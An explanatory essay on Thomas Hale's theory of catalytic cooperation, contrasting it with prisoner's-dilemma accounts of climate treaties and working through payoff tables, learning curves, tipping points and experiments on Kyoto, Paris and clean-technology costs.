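# Catalytic cooperation: falling clean-technology costs, climate participation and the price of restraint in AI

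## Why climate cooperation was seen as a prisoner's dilemma

Catalytic cooperation is cooperation that grows because early action changes the costs and benefits that later actors face. The political scientist Thomas Hale introduced the term in *Catalytic cooperation* (2018) and proposed the idea as a rival to the usual account of climate politics, in which cutting emissions is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Solar power, wind power and batteries are the main test of Hale's idea, because early buyers paid high prices for them and later buyers get them cheaply. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence, where a developer that adds safeguards or delays a release takes on a burden that its competitors may avoid.

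The account that Hale disputes rests on a small piece of arithmetic.

### The payoff table

In this example, two large economies, A and B, each decide whether to cut emissions sharply or carry on as before. The payoffs below, from a classroom exercise (Choe's *Classwork 12*, 2025), are in billions of dollars over ten years, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cuts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
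| **A cuts** | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| **A carries on** | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

If B cuts, A gets 5 by cutting too and 8 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets −2 by cutting and 1 by carrying on. Either way, A gets 3 more by carrying on, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same numbers, so both carry on and each gets 1, when each could have had 5 if both had cut.

The table also shows that when A cuts emissions, A's own payoff drops by 3 and B's rises by 7, whatever B does. This creates an incentive to free ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the sacrifice to others. Promising not to free ride doesn't remove the incentive, because whoever breaks the promise still gains 3. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, adds a second kind, free riding across time, in which people alive now enjoy the consumption that high emissions allow and later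 generations bear the consequences.

The payoffs need not fall in this order. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares the dilemma with two other games that offer the same choices. In the first, each country likes best the outcome in which both cut emissions. Both cutting is then stable, but so is neither cutting, and two countries can stay stuck if each expects the other not to cut. In the second, joint inaction is so catastrophic that a country would rather cut alone than let it happen, but each would much prefer the other to do the cutting, so each waits. Which game governments are in depends on how they rank the outcomes. Most of the economic literature settled on the dilemma, in large part because of the number of countries involved.

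### From two countries to two hundred

The atmosphere mixes everyone's emissions, so a tonne avoided anywhere benefits everybody. In a simple example with a hundred identical countries, a cut costs the country that makes it 10 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. The world gains 100, but the country that pays the 10 gets back only 1. If all cut, each is 90 better off than if none do. But when the other ninety-nine are cutting, the last country gains 99 by not cutting and 90 by cutting.

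Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, wrote this game in general form. When *z* countries cut emissions, a country that holds back gets *pz* and one that cuts gets *qz* − *k*, where *k* is the cost of cutting. In the hundred-country example, *p* and *q* are both 1 and *k* is 10. Barrett also allowed *q* to be larger than *p*, so that cutting becomes more attractive relative to holding back as more countries cut, and called this a kind of increasing returns. But he confined the model to cases where a country still does better by holding back at every value of *z*. That restriction makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and much of what follows depends on whether it holds.

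Real countries can choose how much to cut, which softens the result. In Nordhaus's model they make some cuts, but far too few. A country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to θγ, where γ is the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide and θ is the country's share of the world economy. If the world consisted of ten equal countries, each would act on a tenth of the damage, and together they would make 10 per cent of the efficient effort. Using the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus puts the figure at about 12 per cent.

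Two countries can cooperate and both gain, but cooperation becomes harder as the group grows. This difficulty appears even in a simple model with costs and damages of the general shape Nordhaus assumes. Suppose each unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *x* units costs a country *x*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In a treaty of *n* countries that take account of one another's benefits, each country cuts *n* units.

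- In a treaty of two, each cuts 2 units at a cost of 2. A country that leaves saves 1.5, but both then go back to cutting 1, and the leaver loses 2 units of abatement. It stays.
- In a treaty of four, each cuts 4 units at a cost of 8. A country that leaves saves 7.5. The other three still cut 3 each, so the leaver loses only 6. It goes.

A country breaks even by joining a coalition when it becomes the third member. Nordhaus finds that stable coalitions have two or three countries, however many there are in the world, and Bård Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) reports the same ceiling of three for the standard model. Ten identical countries would form five pairs and reach a fifth of the efficient carbon price.

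Countries deal with each other repeatedly, and in a repeated game the threat of future retaliation can sustain cooperation. But Barrett argued that the threat has to be believable. To punish one defector, the other countries would have to stop cutting emissions, and the more of them there are, the more they harm themselves by doing so. Past some number, they would rather overlook the defection, and the defector knows it. Barrett found that a self-enforcing treaty could hold all of the world's 200 or so countries to full cooperation only if the total gains from cooperation were small.

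Actions are strategic substitutes if more effort by others makes a player do less, and strategic complements if it makes the player do more. In the hundred-country game they are neither, because cutting emissions leaves a country 9 worse off whatever the others do. But climate damage plausibly gets worse at a growing rate, which would make efforts substitutes. In Harstad's example, a country that builds windmills will burn less fuel, so the next tonne emitted anywhere does a little less harm. Other countries then find it worthwhile to emit a little more, which offsets some of the benefit. A government that foresees this builds fewer windmills. It has another reason to hold back if a negotiation is coming, because countries that have already invested can cut cheaply and will come under pressure to accept tighter limits.

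### Kyoto and Paris

If a country always gains by staying out, the natural remedy is a treaty with binding targets and a penalty for staying out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging five per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012, according to the UN climate secretariat's summary, *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*. Developing countries had none. The United States refused to ratify, and Canada, Japan and Russia later declined to take on further commitments. "There were no penalties for dropping out," Nordhaus said in a lecture at IIASA, an Austrian research institute, which reported it in *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014). Martin Weitzman's *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017) argues that Kyoto lacked an enforcement mechanism because its parties didn't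 really want one.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped Kyoto's binding targets. Each country writes its own pledge, revisits it about every five years and faces no penalty if the pledge is weak or missed. Nearly every country joined. Harstad argues in Gilson's *The Paris Climate Deal Gives Countries Options* (2025) that membership is less burdensome under Paris than under Kyoto, so more governments are willing to join and keep their commitments. Even so, the United States left in 2020, rejoined under President Biden and announced a second withdrawal in January 2025.

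### What the economists concluded

Nordhaus, Weitzman and Barrett all judged that the Paris Agreement did not reduce free riding. Their remedies differ, but each is meant to make one country's effort depend on another's.

Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 a tonne, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that stay out. In his simulations, no coalition did more than minimal abatement without such a penalty, but a fairly low tariff drew in most countries as long as the target price was no higher than about $50 a tonne. Weitzman preferred to have countries negotiate a single world carbon price, with each keeping its own revenue. Raising that price would increase a country's own costs but also make every other country cut emissions further, which gives its government a reason to argue for a higher price.

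*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the Paris procedure in a laboratory game in which poker chips represented emissions cuts. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, each group of players had to put enough chips into a common pot to avert a catastrophe, without knowing exactly how many were enough. Players who reviewed one another's pledges set higher goals and promised more, but they contributed barely more than players without the review. The players were not governments, and the experiment doesn't show how a pledge affects investors or voters at home, but the result is a good reason not to treat pledges as cuts.

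Barrett's example of a treaty that works is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It barred trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty and helped poorer members with their costs. India held out at first, then joined in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and the prospect of financial help emerged. Barrett concedes that the comparison with climate is imperfect, because only a narrow range of products used the chemicals, while the whole economy runs on fossil fuels.

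Some political scientists reject the view that climate cooperation is a prisoner's dilemma. Jessica Green of the University of Toronto told Inside Climate News that the main problem is fossil-fuel companies' hold on domestic politics. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger make a related argument. As Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) summarize it in *Comment*, models of collective action imply that countries should match one another's policies and do nothing without a formal agreement to limit free riding.

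The free-riding models don't clearly imply that countries will refuse to act alone or that they will match each other's efforts. In Nordhaus's model, countries make about a tenth of the efficient effort without any treaty. In Harstad's, they do less when others do more, which is the opposite of matching. Evidence that a government acts alone or ignores its neighbours' policies therefore doesn't refute the free-riding account, which makes the account hard to test by observing who acts.

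### The learning curve

Weitzman called Paris "a risky bet" that modest voluntary cuts would give the world time to develop cheap carbon-free technology. The games above mostly take the cost of cutting emissions as given, so they are little help in judging whether the bet is a good one. In Harstad's basic model, for instance, a unit of green capacity costs the same no matter how much anyone has already built.

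For many manufactured goods that is false. Their unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as the learning curve:

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units ever produced, C₁ is the cost of the first one, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20 per cent (b ≈ 0.32), a cost of 100 falls to 80 after one doubling and to 64 after two.

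Doubling production from one unit takes one more unit, but doubling it from a million takes a million more. The earliest purchases therefore lower the price most, and they are also the most expensive. If producers sell and learn across borders, x counts everybody's production, so a country that buys early lowers the price for countries that have bought nothing. Economists call a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it a spillover. The formula describes a pattern but doesn't establish that production causes the fall in cost, and research or cheaper materials could explain some of it.

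The dilemma can disappear if the cost of cutting emissions falls far enough as other countries cut. In the payoff table, cutting costs a country 3 on balance. Suppose A moves first and its purchases lower B's cost by 4. B then gets 9 by cutting and 8 by carrying on, so it cuts without any treaty or tariff. If A can foresee this, it has a reason to cut first, because it ends up with 5 instead of 1. In the hundred-country game, the cost doesn't fall far enough. If each country that cuts counts as one unit of production and the learning rate is 20 per cent, the cost falls from 10 for the first country to about 2.3 for the hundredth. The hundredth country still gets back only 1, so it loses by cutting.

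## Hale's theory of catalytic cooperation

The hundred-country game assumes that a country gains nothing from its cut except a slightly cooler climate, and that all countries are alike. Hale drops both assumptions in a 2020 article in *Global Environmental Politics*. He argues that important parts of climate mitigation have three features missing from the standard model: joint goods, preference heterogeneity and increasing returns. He claims only that these features make catalytic cooperation possible.

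### The three conditions

An action yields joint goods when it brings both private and shared benefits. Closing a coal plant slows warming everywhere and cleans the air of the nearest city, which benefits whatever other countries do. Hale (2020), in *The Paris agreement survived the Trump administration. What happens now?*, mentions cleaner air and energy security as reasons to act alone, and adds pressure from citizens, consumers and investors who care about the climate. Governments may well respond to that pressure, but counting it as a private benefit makes the idea hard to refute, because one can nearly always find some private motive after a government has acted. Air pollution and fuel imports are less prone to this problem because researchers can measure them beforehand.

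Preference heterogeneity means that actors differ in how much they gain from acting. A sunny country that imports its fuel gains more from solar panels than a cloudy one with its own coal. When countries differ, some may be willing to start even if others refuse, whereas if they were all alike, they would all refuse if one did. Hale's actors include cities, provinces and companies as well as countries, so many actors could go first.

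With increasing returns, each act makes the next one cheaper or more rewarding. Hale gives the example of renewable energy. Early investment by leaders such as California and Germany lowered prices so far that renewables now compete with fossil fuels in many uses. This learning curve is one way that returns can increase. As Aykut, Morena and Foyer (2020) describe the theory in *‘Incantatory’ governance*, growing numbers of followers may also set off a "norm cascade", in which a practice spreads because governments come to expect it of one another. Solar prices are good evidence about the learning curve but poor evidence about norm cascades.

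Private benefits can end the prisoner's dilemma, at least for some countries. Increasing returns are not enough by themselves, since Barrett's version of the dilemma also included them.

### An illustration with ten countries

This example is not Hale's, and its figures are invented. Ten countries, A to J, can each adopt a clean technology once. A country's private benefit is everything it gets from its own adoption. The first adopter pays 100, and the price falls by 20 per cent each time the number of adopters doubles. A country adopts if its private benefit is at least equal to the current price, without considering what happens later. The table shows the price each country would face if every country above it had already adopted.

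| Country | Private benefit | Price | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| B | 78 | 80 | −2 |
| C | 72 | 70.2 | 1.8 |
| D | 66 | 64 | 2 |
| E | 60 | 59.6 | 0.4 |
| F | 57 | 56.2 | 0.8 |
| G | 50 | 53.4 | −3.4 |
| H | 40 | 51.2 | −11.2 |
| I | 30 | 49.3 | −19.3 |
| J | 20 | 47.7 | −27.7 |

Country A adopts because it values the technology at 105 and the price is 100. The price then drops to 80, but B values the technology at only 78, so adoption stalls after one country. C would pay 70.2, but the price will stay at 80 until another country buys.

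A subsidy of 2 lets B break even, so B adopts. C, D, E and F then adopt in turn without a subsidy. G values the technology at 50 but faces a price of 53.4, so adoption stops again, now at six countries.

If the price stayed at 100, only A would still adopt. Bringing in B to F would then take 167 in subsidies, compared with 2 before.

Heterogeneity has a more mixed effect, making adoption cheaper to start but harder to complete. If all ten countries had the average private benefit, 57.8, nobody would buy at 100. Someone would have to cover the losses of five adopters, about 85 in all, before the sixth could buy unaided at 56.2. The rest would then follow, and adoption would reach ten countries instead of six.

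Joint goods matter at every step. A country that gained only a climate benefit of 10 from adopting would never buy, because the price never falls below 47.7.

G, H, I and J still pose the old problem. Suppose that each adoption also brings a climate benefit of 10 to each of the other nine countries. If J adopts after everyone else, J loses 27.7 and the others gain 90 between them. If all four adopted in turn, each would end up better off than if none did, J by 2.3 and the others by more. Yet H, I and J would each lose by adopting, whatever the other countries did, and G would adopt unaided only after two of those three had adopted and brought the price below 50.

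Richer countries could pay them to adopt. A gains 10 from each further adoption, so it might cover G's shortfall of 3.4 on its own, but it would not cover H's shortfall of 11.2. Several countries would have to share H's subsidy, and each would rather leave it to the others, which is free riding again.

### Why starting is the hard part

Hale concludes that under his three conditions the chief barrier to cooperation is the lack of an incentive to act in the first place, not the threat of free riding. A free rider also lacks an incentive to act. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask what a country would do if the others had already acted. J would stay out however many countries had gone before it, whereas C stays out only because too few have. Threatening C with a tariff might work, but paying 2 to B would be more direct, since it gives C a price it likes.

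B's need for a subsidy is a little odd. Counting the climate benefit of 10 from each adoption, B would lose 2 by adopting but gain 40 from the four countries that follow. A would gain 50 from the five adoptions that the subsidy sets off. Either country could profitably pay the 2 if it foresaw the whole sequence. But the 2 is due now, while the larger gain depends on the price falling as expected and on four other governments' decisions.

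Hale's later book, *Long Problems* (2024), bears on this hesitation, though it is more about time than cooperation. He defines a long problem as one whose causes and effects span more than one human generation. Such a problem calls for action before people feel its effects, which he calls the early action paradox. Hale told Maertens in *Governing long problems* (2024) that early on, the problem is uncertain, few people pay attention to it, and opponents of action thrive. According to a review of the book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, those who would bear most of the costs of acting now obstruct action because those costs are known and the future benefits are not.

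*Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded*, a post by the blogger Milan, quotes Hale's point that supporters of a long-term policy must defend it permanently, while opponents need to win only once to block it. A catalytic strategy may have an advantage here over a carbon tax or an emissions cap. If a later government cancels B's subsidy after B has bought, C still faces a price of 70.2. If the cancellation comes earlier, the price is still 80 and the effort has achieved nothing. Early support therefore has to last for some time, but perhaps not permanently.

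Increasing returns also give countries a new reason to wait. Suppose B's private benefit were 104 instead of 78. Both A and B could then profitably go first at 100, but whichever went second would pay only 80, so each would prefer the other to begin. Waiting for the other to bring the price down is also free riding, so Hale's diagnosis is safest where one actor is so much keener than the rest that nobody else would go first.

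Catalytic cooperation also differs from conditional cooperation, in which governments do more because others are doing their share. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) uses conditional cooperation to explain why some countries strengthened their climate targets. Both theories predict that action by some will lead others to act, but they differ on what happens if the leaders give up. A country that was reciprocating then has a reason to stop, while one that bought solar panels because they were cheap does not.

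### Catalytic institutions

If the main obstacle is that too few actors have a reason to start, an international institution can help without punishing anyone. Hale calls an institution catalytic if it works by shifting actors' preferences and strategies towards cooperation over time. In the illustration, an institution could do this by subsidising B, providing technical help that cut B's costs by 2, or showing B through a study that it had underestimated the harm from its own smog.

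Hale reads the Paris Agreement as an institution of this kind. Hale (2016), in *All Hands on Deck*, describes the Paris summit as consolidating a move from a "regulatory" to a "catalytic and facilitative" model. His 2020 account of how the agreement works has several parts:

- **A common goal with national pledges.** A keen country can start without waiting for a reluctant one.
- **Repeated pledges.** In the illustration C refuses at 80 and accepts at 70.2, so it helps if somebody asks C again.
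- **Review.** Governments learn from one another's policies and build the capacity to do more, which may do the same work as the subsidy of 2.
- **A place for cities, companies and others.** A national government may see little gain in acting while one of its cities sees a good deal.

If a treaty asked all ten countries to commit at the opening price, and each judged by that price alone, only A would sign. Hale makes a similar complaint about the older UN climate process. According to DT Next's *Radical approach*, a newspaper column on *Long Problems*, he objects that nothing is settled until every country agrees on every point. He regards this as a case of institutional lag, his term for institutions that no longer fit a problem that has changed.

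The procedure is legally binding, as Aykut and colleagues explain, but the pledged results are not. They think most accounts of Paris neglect how much it relies on symbols and public announcements. Laurence Tubiana, a French diplomat who helped design the agreement, called it a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because a shared expectation of a low-carbon future would help bring that future about. Expectations can plausibly affect prices in this way. A manufacturer that expects C, D, E and F to buy may build a larger factory before they do, which may lower the price. But if the manufacturer doubts the announcements, it won't build, and the price may not fall as expected.

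In *The politics of decarbonization and the catalytic impact of subnational climate experiments*, Bernstein and Hoffmann (2018) similarly interpret the Paris Agreement as a shift from sharing out commitments to promoting change through many separate initiatives. They identify three political mechanisms by which a local initiative can spread or become hard to undo: it comes to seem normal, builds skills and administrative capacity, and creates a coalition with an interest in keeping it.

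Coalitions complicate the ten-country illustration, which treats each country as one buyer with one private benefit. In practice, a solar subsidy benefits installers and threatens coal miners, and a government has to deal with both. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, find that since the Paris Agreement, research has shifted from free riding between countries towards this kind of conflict within them. Some of the work they review fits well with Hale's idea that early action can change later preferences. A government that favours clean energy can strengthen the industries and voters who will defend its policies after it leaves office. But early obstruction can also change later preferences, because a government that favours fossil fuels can weaken those same groups by withholding support from renewables.

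### Does Paris fit the description?

In 2020 Hale cited the Paris Agreement's survival as a sign that the catalytic model was right. After President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, other countries stayed, and many American states, cities and businesses promised to keep to the agreement's aims. By the end of 2020 China, Japan and South Korea had announced net-zero targets, meaning they would eventually remove as much greenhouse gas as they emitted. Hale acknowledged that global emissions were still rising.

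This evidence is weaker than it looks. The agreement requires little of its members, so few governments had much to gain by following the United States out. A demanding treaty that survived the loss of such a large member would be stronger evidence. Net-zero targets set for decades ahead are also easy to announce, because later governments will have to meet them.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of *Long Problems* gives a more impressive comparison, reporting that the world was heading for average warming of 4.3°C before the agreement came into force and will reach 2.3°C if governments keep all their current commitments. Hale argues that a definite goal helps by giving governments a benchmark and others a way to hold them to account. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the treaty and how much to cheaper technology, which would have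 let governments promise more in any case.

Hale writes that the agreement provides a broad framework but lacks concrete drivers, and that sectors such as steel and shipping may need their own arrangements. As countries move away from fossil fuels, he expects the industries and countries that depend on them to fight harder, because their survival is at stake. In the illustration, a fossil-fuel exporter might be J, or it might belong below J with a negative private benefit, in which case it would not adopt solar panels even if they were free.

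Assessments of the Paris Agreement depend partly on how one defines the problem. Patt, Rajamani and colleagues (2022), in *International cooperation*, a chapter of the UN climate panel's assessment report, find that writers who treat climate change as a problem of the global commons tend to be pessimistic about the agreement. They look at total emissions, which have kept growing. Those who treat it as a technological transition tend to be more hopeful. They look at the cost and spread of low-carbon technologies, because emissions may respond only after a long delay.

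Because of that delay, disappointing emissions figures are weaker evidence against Hale's theory, at least for a while. But falling prices alone don't show that the theory is right, because cheap solar panels could have gone mostly to countries that would have bought them anyway. For the theory to be right, early purchases must have lowered the price, and the lower price must have changed what later countries did.

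## What formal models add: when lower costs overcome free riding and when they do not

Scott Barrett's 1998 model let cooperation become more attractive as more countries cut emissions, but never attractive enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (2022), in *Getting to Zero*, drops that restriction. Countries choose at the same time between an old technology, which can reduce emissions but never end them, and a new one, which emits nothing and gets cheaper with each country that switches. If the cost falls only a little, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If it falls far enough, there are two stable outcomes, one in which every country switches and one in which none does. The countries then have to coordinate to get from the second to the first.

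### Tipping points

An earlier version of Barrett's model, from 2006, shows how far the cost has to fall before countries adopt on their own. As Narita and Wagner (2011) describe it in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, each adoption brings every country a benefit *b*, and adopting costs a country *c*(*N* − *m*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of countries and *m* is the number of others that have adopted. Leaving ordinary emissions cuts aside, a country gains by adopting once *m* exceeds *N*(1 − *b*/*c*). In the hundred-country game, *b* is 1 and *c* is 10, so the tipping point is 90. Each country does better by not adopting until more than 90 others have adopted, after which the rest adopt unaided.

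The tipping point exists only because the cost falls so steeply. Under this formula, the hundredth country pays 0.1. With the earlier 20 per cent learning rate, it would still pay more than its benefit of 1, so there would be no tipping point.

Where there is a tipping point, a treaty can help countries get past it. In Barrett's 2022 model, countries first decide whether to join, the members then decide together whether to switch, and outsiders choose last. Members switch only if there are enough of them to pass the tipping point, so joining carries little risk, and in the model every country joins and switches.

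Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, ask how few countries could start the process. They call a group a tipping set if its members, by changing their choices, can make it worthwhile for all the others to follow. In one of their examples, ten players decide whether to join a treaty. Joining pays a player the number of others who have joined. Staying out pays 0.91 to player one, 1.82 to player two, and so on up to 9.1 for player ten. At first nobody has joined. If player ten joins, player one can get 1 by joining instead of 0.91 by staying out, and so joins too. Player two can then get 2 instead of 1.82, and the cascade continues through player nine.

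Heal and Kunreuther treat the outcome in which all ten have joined as stable, but with their numbers it isn't quite. Player ten ends up with 9 and could get 9.1 by leaving, which would set off the cascade in reverse. The other nine have gained about 40 between them and could easily make up the missing 0.1, but one of them has to provide it.

For a climate treaty, Heal and Kunreuther show that a tipping set exists under three conditions: joining gets cheaper as more countries join, staying out has a cost that doesn't shrink, and once enough countries have joined, staying out costs more than joining. The third condition matters most because they assume that outsiders enjoy the same climate as members. As long as joining costs anything, a country therefore needs to lose something by staying out, and they suggest a carbon tariff or exclusion from an influential group. Clean technology could meet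 the third condition without a tariff if it became cheaper than fossil fuel.

Heal and Kunreuther's example of a single country tipping the rest is unleaded petrol. The switch required a substitute for lead, redesigned engines and converted refineries. The United States moved first and developed the substitute and the engines, so other countries had to pay only for converting their refineries. Japanese and European carmakers already had to build engines for unleaded fuel because they exported to America. Italian refineries and filling stations also began supplying it for German tourists several years before Italy formally adopted it. Heal and Kunreuther infer that adoption then cost Italy very little, though they acknowledge that there are no formal studies.

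In Barrett's model and in the ten-player example, a country's payoff depends on how many others have adopted, not on the order in which they did so. An early adopter therefore recovers its losses when the others follow. This assumption suits technologies that become more useful as more countries adopt them. Ships that burn ammonia, one of Barrett's examples, need ports that supply it, so every new port benefits the ships already in service. The assumption fits solar panels less well, because a country that bought them at the old price gets no refund when the price falls, although its next purchase will be cheaper.

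Even with a network, the first countries may hesitate. Narita and Wagner divide countries into frontrunners, which can adopt now and can't go back, and followers, which can adopt only later. In one case they consider, the frontrunners gain if the followers adopt and lose if they don't, while the followers will adopt only if the frontrunners have. Either every country adopts or none does, depending on what the frontrunners expect. Frontrunners that expect the followers to adopt go first and turn out to be right, while pessimistic frontrunners hold back and never learn whether the followers would have joined them.

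This gives some support to the idea that the Paris Agreement could work as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But as Narita and Wagner point out, the followers' promises matter here, because it is the frontrunners who need reassurance. A long-term emissions target from a country that can't yet afford the technology might therefore help, if the frontrunners believe it.

### Who pays to make the technology cheap

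Cheaper technology can end free riding on emissions cuts but still leave countries free riding on the research spending that made it cheap. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009) study the second problem in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* In their model, identical countries first choose how much to spend on research, and each then decides whether to adopt the resulting technology. The cost of adopting depends only on total research spending, whoever paid for it. Each adoption brings every country a benefit of 1, so a country will adopt in its own interest once the cost falls to 1.

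Suppose there are ten countries and it takes 50 in research to bring each country's cost of adopting a clean technology down to 1. If all of them then adopt it, each receives 10 and pays 1, a gain of 9. A country that paid for all the research would lose 41, but if the ten split the bill, each would pay 5 towards the research and still gain 4 overall. Barrett describes the general case, in which the research costs more than any one country would gain from it but less than all of them would gain together. Each country would like the technology to be cheap but would prefer that another country paid for the research.

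One stable outcome is that nobody pays, but an equal split is also stable. If one country withholds its 5, the total reaches only 45 and adopting still costs more than 1. Nobody then adopts, and that country loses its gain of 4. Hoel and de Zeeuw find that an equal split can hold as long as the research needed costs no more than *N*(*N* − 1), which is 90 for ten countries. Above that limit, a coalition can still form to pay for research and adopt the technology, but it will be only just large enough to break even, so it achieves very little.

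The equal split holds because every contribution is decisive. If the countries are identical, the technology is unattractive to all of them until the last payment arrives. But real buyers differ, and costs fall gradually with experience, so spending 45 instead of 50 might raise the price slightly and lose one adopter. A country that kept its 5 would then lose a benefit of 1 and pay a little more for its panels. It would therefore keep the 5, and the other nine could reason the same way.

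### Keeping the gains or sharing them

Outsiders have less reason to help pay for cheaper clean technology if they will get it anyway, but less reason to adopt clean technology if they are denied the cheaper version. Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni (2014) tested how these effects balance in *Luring others into climate action*, using an experiment at Bocconi University in Milan with 434 participants in groups of seven.

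Each player had 50 units to divide between a dirty project and a clean one. Each unit in the dirty project earned its owner 10 but took 1 from every player in the group, including the owner. Each unit in the clean project earned 6 and harmed nobody. If a group put more than 105 units into the dirty project, it had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. Before investing, players could join a coalition whose members accepted a limit on their dirty investment. Non-members saw how many had joined and then invested as they liked. In some versions, each member also raised the return on the clean project by 2 or 7 per cent, either for members alone or for everyone.

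| Rise in clean return per member | Who received it | Average number of members | Groups that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.7 | 83% |
| 2% | Members | 2.5 | 81% |
| 2% | Everyone | 1.8 | 68% |
| 7% | Members | 4.3 | 56% |
| 7% | Everyone | 2.5 | 59% |

In its summary of the study, the Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy, which supported the work, expects 40 per cent fewer countries to sign an agreement that shares clean innovation with outsiders. The figure comes from the two bottom rows, where average membership fell from 4.3 to 2.5 players. In the versions with smaller gains, membership fell from 2.5 to 1.8, or nearly 30 per cent.

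When the gains were small, sharing them with outsiders cut the failure rate from 81 to 68 per cent, even though the coalition had fewer members, because outsiders reduced their average dirty investment from 29.4 units to 23.6. When the gains were large, sharing made little difference to the failure rate, but groups put an average of 139 units into the dirty project with sharing, compared with 117 when members kept the gains. Bosetti and colleagues conclude that members should keep gains that are large enough to attract a big coalition and share smaller ones.

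The clean project was never more profitable than the dirty one in this experiment. Even if all seven players joined in the most generous version, the clean project paid 8.9 per unit, while the dirty project paid 9 after subtracting the owner's share of the damage. The experiment therefore tests the effect of narrowing the profit gap without closing it. If clean technology became cheaper than dirty technology, as it does for later adopters in Hale's theory, outsiders would probably respond more strongly.

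*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards for members with sanctions on outsiders, in a model where regions can join or leave a coalition as the world warms. Rewards, which include shared technology, sustain coalitions about as large as sanctions do and leave the regions better off overall, but sanctions cut emissions more. This difference is partly built into the model, because membership makes production more valuable and production causes emissions. Technology that replaced fossil fuels would weaken the link between production and emissions.

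A lower cost may also fail to reach outsiders at all. *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (Karatayev, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2020) models players in regional groups. Players reconsider one at a time whether to cut emissions, and they tend to copy whichever choice has the higher payoff in their own region. Occasionally a chance event, such as a natural disaster, makes a player choose at random. Cutting emissions has a cost and the payoffs include no climate benefit, so the only reward for cutting is avoiding sanctions, which take effect once enough players support them.

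Worldwide sanctions fail if players attempt them from the start, because too few ever support them. Regional sanctions work, but slowly. If players begin with regional sanctions and switch to worldwide ones once enough of them are cutting emissions, 80 per cent commit in half the time it would take with regional sanctions alone.

In an extension of the model, the cost of cutting emissions starts higher and drops once the share of a region's players who cut them passes a threshold. Karatayev and colleagues find that this makes switching to worldwide sanctions 19 per cent more valuable. The lower cost doesn't spread across regional borders, so regions below the threshold still face the higher cost and need more outside pressure. If solar panels had become cheap only in Germany and California, the rest of the world would have been in that position.

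### The penalty for investing early

Paying early can also weaken a country's position in later negotiations. In Harstad's model, identical countries build renewable capacity, then negotiate limits on emissions, and then use energy. The treaty does not cover investment. Once the capacity is built, the countries still value energy equally, so they agree on limits that give each the same total. If that total is 100 units, a country with 30 units of wind power may emit 70, and one with 10 may emit 90. The first country has paid for 20 more units of wind power but gets no more energy than the second. Its extra wind power reduces emissions, but every country shares that benefit.

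Economists call this a hold-up problem. Harstad finds that countries that foresee it may invest less before climate talks than they would if no talks were coming. A series of short agreements can leave every country worse off than having no agreement, especially if renewable capacity is expensive and long-lasting. Spillovers make that outcome more likely. As a sign that the problem is real, he cites a 2008 *New York Times* report that leaders seeking concessions said countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

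Countries can avoid this problem by agreeing the limits first and keeping them in place long enough to build afterwards. If a country may emit 70 whatever it builds, each extra unit of wind power gives it an extra unit of energy. The problem returns as the agreement nears its end, because a windmill will outlast it. Harstad would tighten the limits towards the end to keep countries investing. An agreement can't sensibly run for ever, because nobody knows what limits will be right in several decades. Kyoto's two commitment periods lasted five and eight years. Under the Paris Agreement, nobody can assign an early investor a tighter limit, but other governments can still press it to promise more.

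Two of Harstad's results are more encouraging. A country with plenty of renewable capacity gains less from breaking a treaty, so early investment makes its promises more believable. The hold-up problem can itself deter free riding. If one country stays out of a treaty, the rest may sign only a short agreement, hoping it will join the next one. Until then they invest less, which harms the country that stayed out as well. The prospect of that harm can hold together coalitions of more than three countries.

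### Reasons to pay first

The ten countries that need 50 for research are identical, and their only gain is a better climate. Suppose instead that one of them, because it is larger or more exposed to climate damage, gets 6 from each adoption. It would gain 9 by paying the whole 50 itself. The others could then pay nothing and the research would still be funded. This may be unfair, but everyone would get a cheap technology. If the research cost 70, however, that country would refuse to pay alone, although the technology would be worth 140 to the ten countries together.

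Energy security, one of the private benefits Hale mentions, gives a fuel importer a good reason to buy solar panels but a weaker reason to buy them early. If panels cost 100 today and will cost 80 in five years, buying now makes sense only if five years of lower imports are worth more than 20. If enough importers wait, the price may take longer than five years to fall to 80.

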